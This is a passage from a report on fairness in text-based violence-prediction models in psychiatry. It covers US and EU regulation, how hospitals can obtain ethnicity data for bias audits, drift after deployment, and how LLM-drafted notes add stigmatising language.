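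### What American law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote a rule for decision tools, section 92.210 of *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, 2024). The rule covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so it would cover a model that predicts violence.

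Under the rule, a hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools. Since 1 May 2025, it has also had to make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools with "input variables or factors" that measure one of these attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The definition of national origin includes linguistic characteristics, but religion is not on the list, so the rule does not directly cover Mr A.'s question about church.

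Two later changes affect the rule's reach. In October 2025, a federal court in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* struck down the provisions on gender identity, though HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remained in force. In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the earlier regulations had prohibited conduct with either a discriminatory purpose or a discriminatory effect.

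A racial gap in false alarms alone is therefore no longer enough to violate the Title VI regulations. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. Its announcement does not mention section 92.210. Because Section 1557's protection against racial discrimination comes from Title VI, a hospital might argue that the same limit applies under Section 1557. That argument would not extend to sex, age or disability discrimination, because those protections come from other laws.

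### Is a note an input variable?

Section 92.210 does not mention free text. A hospital could argue that a nursing note records a patient's condition and is not a variable that measures sex or race. The preamble gives this reading some support. HHS explained there that hospitals need not identify every tool whose inputs measure these attributes indirectly, because there are too many possible indirect measures.

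This argument seems weak for sex. A model based on word counts has columns for "he" and "she", which measure sex about as directly as a gender field does. A model that averages embeddings has no such columns, but it uses the same words as input. It would be odd if a hospital could avoid the duty by changing how its software turns words into numbers.

Race is a harder case because once a developer has deleted the explicit terms, only proxies remain, and those look like the indirect measures that HHS exempted. But the exemption covers only the duty to identify tools. HHS also wrote that discrimination by proxy is still prohibited and that hospitals should be cautious with tools "known to use indirect measures". A leakage test can give a hospital part of that knowledge, so hospitals have an unfortunate incentive not to run one.

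Disability alone may be enough to bring a model trained on psychiatric notes under the rule. The rule's definition of disability includes mental impairments that substantially limit a major life activity, and also a record of such an impairment, which many psychiatric notes are. One could object that almost every clinical tool would then measure disability, which would make the duty to single out certain tools pointless. A psychiatric hospital would still be safer treating every model trained on its notes as covered.

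Hospitals may struggle to find out what a purchased model uses. HHS did not require them to obtain developers' datasets, and noted that a separate federal rule makes suppliers of certified health record software provide information about their tools. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes a December 2025 proposal to remove those "model card" requirements. The government planned to finalise the proposal in August 2026. A hospital that buys a text model should therefore make sure its contract includes a right to this information.

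### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, but these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the deadline for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027 and left their duties unchanged. The deadline for other high-risk systems moved to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

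The date that applies to a violence model depends on the model's legal classification. If it counts as high-risk because it is medical device software, the later date probably applies. Models built and used only for research are exempt under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so an experiment on old Utrecht notes would not be covered until the hospital used the model on a ward.

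The data governance duties include looking for possible biases and correcting them. They are not worded in terms of input variables, so the American question of how such wording applies to prose doesn't arise in the same form. The difficulty in Europe is getting the data needed to check for bias.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

An auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, but data protection law discourages hospitals from collecting sensitive information they don't need for care. Patients may also have good reasons not to give it. Someone the police brought in, for example, may not believe that the question is for his benefit.

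The 2026 amendment addresses this conflict in a new Article 4a. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission extends to some other systems and to the organisations that use them. Ordinary data protection law still applies. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

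The deletion requirement fits a single audit better than continuous monitoring. A hospital that deletes patients' ethnicity data after correcting a gap can't check next year whether the gap has come back, unless it collects the data again. It could keep the group totals from each audit, which would at least allow comparisons over time.

Asking patients is usually the most accurate way to obtain a missing attribute. It is best to ask when they are calmer, explain the purpose, and store the answers where treating staff can't see them. But patients can refuse, and if those who have been restrained before are less willing to answer, the audit will leave out many of the people it most needs to include.

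Linkage means matching hospital records with another source, such as a population register. An outside body could do the matching and return only the number of errors in each group, although even a count can identify someone in a small group. The matching also reveals to another organisation who has been in a psychiatric hospital, and a register may record country of birth, which is not the same as ethnicity.

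The last option is to infer the attribute, for example from surnames. The errors usually make a gap look smaller, as errors in recorded race do. If they are unrelated to the model's own errors, an auditor can correct for them:

true gap = measured gap ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of patients labelled as minority who really are, and b is the same share for the majority label. With a = 0.64 and b = 0.98, a measured gap of 3.7 points implies a true gap of about 6. The hospital still has to ask a sample of patients their ethnicity to estimate a and b. The method also assigns an ethnic label, possibly a wrong one, to people who never gave one.

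Inferring ethnicity from the notes themselves is worse. A patient whose notes contain many stereotyped words would be more likely to receive the minority label and to get a high violence score. The two kinds of error would then be related, so the formula would no longer work.

### After release

A model that passed its audit can become unfair when the notes change, even if nobody changes the model. If the hospital adds the heading "Risk of aggression" to its admission form, the word "aggression", which used to distinguish some patients, will appear in everyone's notes. New staff can change the notes more subtly. A new head nurse may teach colleagues to write "walked to the office four times" instead of "agitated", and the model may then miss patients it would previously have flagged.

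The invented ward could not detect such changes quickly by counting flags, because with only about 21 admissions a month, the monthly share of patients flagged is uncertain by about ±14 percentage points. Before a new form goes into use, the auditor can run a faster test by adding the new heading to a few hundred old notes, running the model again and checking whether men's and women's scores move by different amounts.

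Labels change too, because staff act on flags. Suppose the ward's next 1,000 admissions are just like those in the audit, and that conversations with nurses prevent violence in half of the flagged men who would have become violent but in none of the women. The reweighed model flags 28 men who would have become violent, and 14 of them now have no incident. Those 14 count as false positives, so the men's measured false positive rate rises from 10.0% to 12.7%. The gap between men and women grows from 3.3 points to about 6, although the model is the same and its flags have helped 14 men and the people around them.

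The opposite can also happen if nurses who have seen a flag watch the patient more closely and report a threat they would otherwise have ignored, which makes the flag look correct. In either case, retraining on the new labels would build the staff's response into the model. The ward should record what staff did after every flag. The hospital could also introduce the model on one ward at a time and calculate scores on the other wards without showing them to anyone. The labels from those other wards would not be influenced by flags.

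### When a language model drafts the note

Large language models that draft notes may change a text-based model's input more than any new form would. *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2026) reports that clinicians at Johns Hopkins have used AI transcription tools for more than a year. Researchers there have only now received $150,000 to study how the tools affect the documentation of mental health symptoms and social circumstances, including in psychiatric clinics. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, said "we just don't have an evidence base" for hospitals' assumption that the tools will improve care or leave it unchanged.

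There are two reasons to expect some effect on bias. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* points out that models trained on human-written notes reflect the biases in those notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how staff copy old text into new notes, so a term such as "non-compliant" can follow a patient from one team to the next.

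Yang and colleagues measured how often language models use stigmatising terms when they reason about real clinical data. They searched the models' reasoning for these terms with a language-processing system that psychiatrists had validated. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarises their results for 107 models, each tested on 35 tasks.

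It found such terms in 84% of the combinations, but the average rates were only about 2%. If a rate of 2% means two responses in a hundred, 100 responses have an 87% chance of including at least one with a stigmatising term, so the 84% figure sounds worse than it is. Reasoning models had a higher rate than other models (2.35% against 1.70%), while medical models did not differ significantly from general ones.

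The more important result for drafted notes is that in about 20% of the combinations, the models produced more stigmatising language than the original notes contained. Changing the instructions reduced the rate by up to 92% without making the models less accurate.

Yesil Science's other conclusion, that biased wording makes a model's reasoning worse, rests on a correlation of −0.304 between stigma rates and accuracy, which doesn't establish causation. Weaker models may do worse on both measures, and a correlation of this size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy.

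*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that stigmatising language in notes skews the clinical decisions of large language models that read them. A tool that drafts notes could also add stereotypes. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues) found racial and gender stereotypes about disease in 36,000 clinical vignettes from two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The patients in those vignettes were invented, and a tool that summarises a real conversation has less scope to make up details.

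Drafting tools might also reduce bias, for instance by writing "reports" for every patient where some clinicians write "claims". A ward can test how drafting affects its violence model by keeping both the clinician's own note and the software's draft for a few hundred patients, scoring both versions, and comparing how much the score changes in each group. It should also mark which notes began as drafts, because otherwise nobody will be able to separate them later.

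### What hospitals do now

Psychiatric hospitals have published more about their principles for AI than about their decisions on particular models. At CAMH, the Toronto hospital where researchers audited the aggression model, another project aims to predict readmission and other bad outcomes after discharge. Lustig, Hassan and colleagues (2025) describe the project's governance framework, which covers ethics, transparency and fairness, in *Improved Outcomes in Mental Healthcare Using Artificial Intelligence*. They prefer structured data and interpretable models. Patients flagged in this project can be referred to a well-resourced outpatient clinic. Because the referral is a benefit, equal opportunity would be a more suitable measure than equal false positive rates.

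CAMH is still working out its rules for using AI to predict violence. Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, set out a plan to review the ethical and legal literature and use the results in the hospital's internal AI policies. People with lived experience helped to frame the question, whereas the Utrecht interviews included no patients. The researchers also plan to interview lawyers, psychiatrists and civilians involved in the tribunal that rules on involuntary admission. They note that patients judged at high risk often face restraints, injections or involuntary hospitalisation. Duke University's hospitals and Waypoint, a mental health hospital in Ontario, have already piloted AI risk tools or early warning systems.

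It is hard to say how often clinical AI studies check fairness. The closest figure for psychiatry comes from the review of 52 articles on language processing in mental health, none of which gave results by demographic group. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* found 467 papers, but it searched only for studies of fairness, so its count doesn't show what share of all clinical AI research checks for it.

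Its counts show what those studies examined. Race or ethnicity was covered in 56% and sex or gender in 52%, while religion and sexual orientation were covered in one paper each. Two-thirds used only public datasets, which are weak evidence about any particular hospital's patients. Only 4% used measures of individual fairness, which include word-swap tests. All 467 papers used retrospective data, so none followed a model forward from when staff began acting on its flags.
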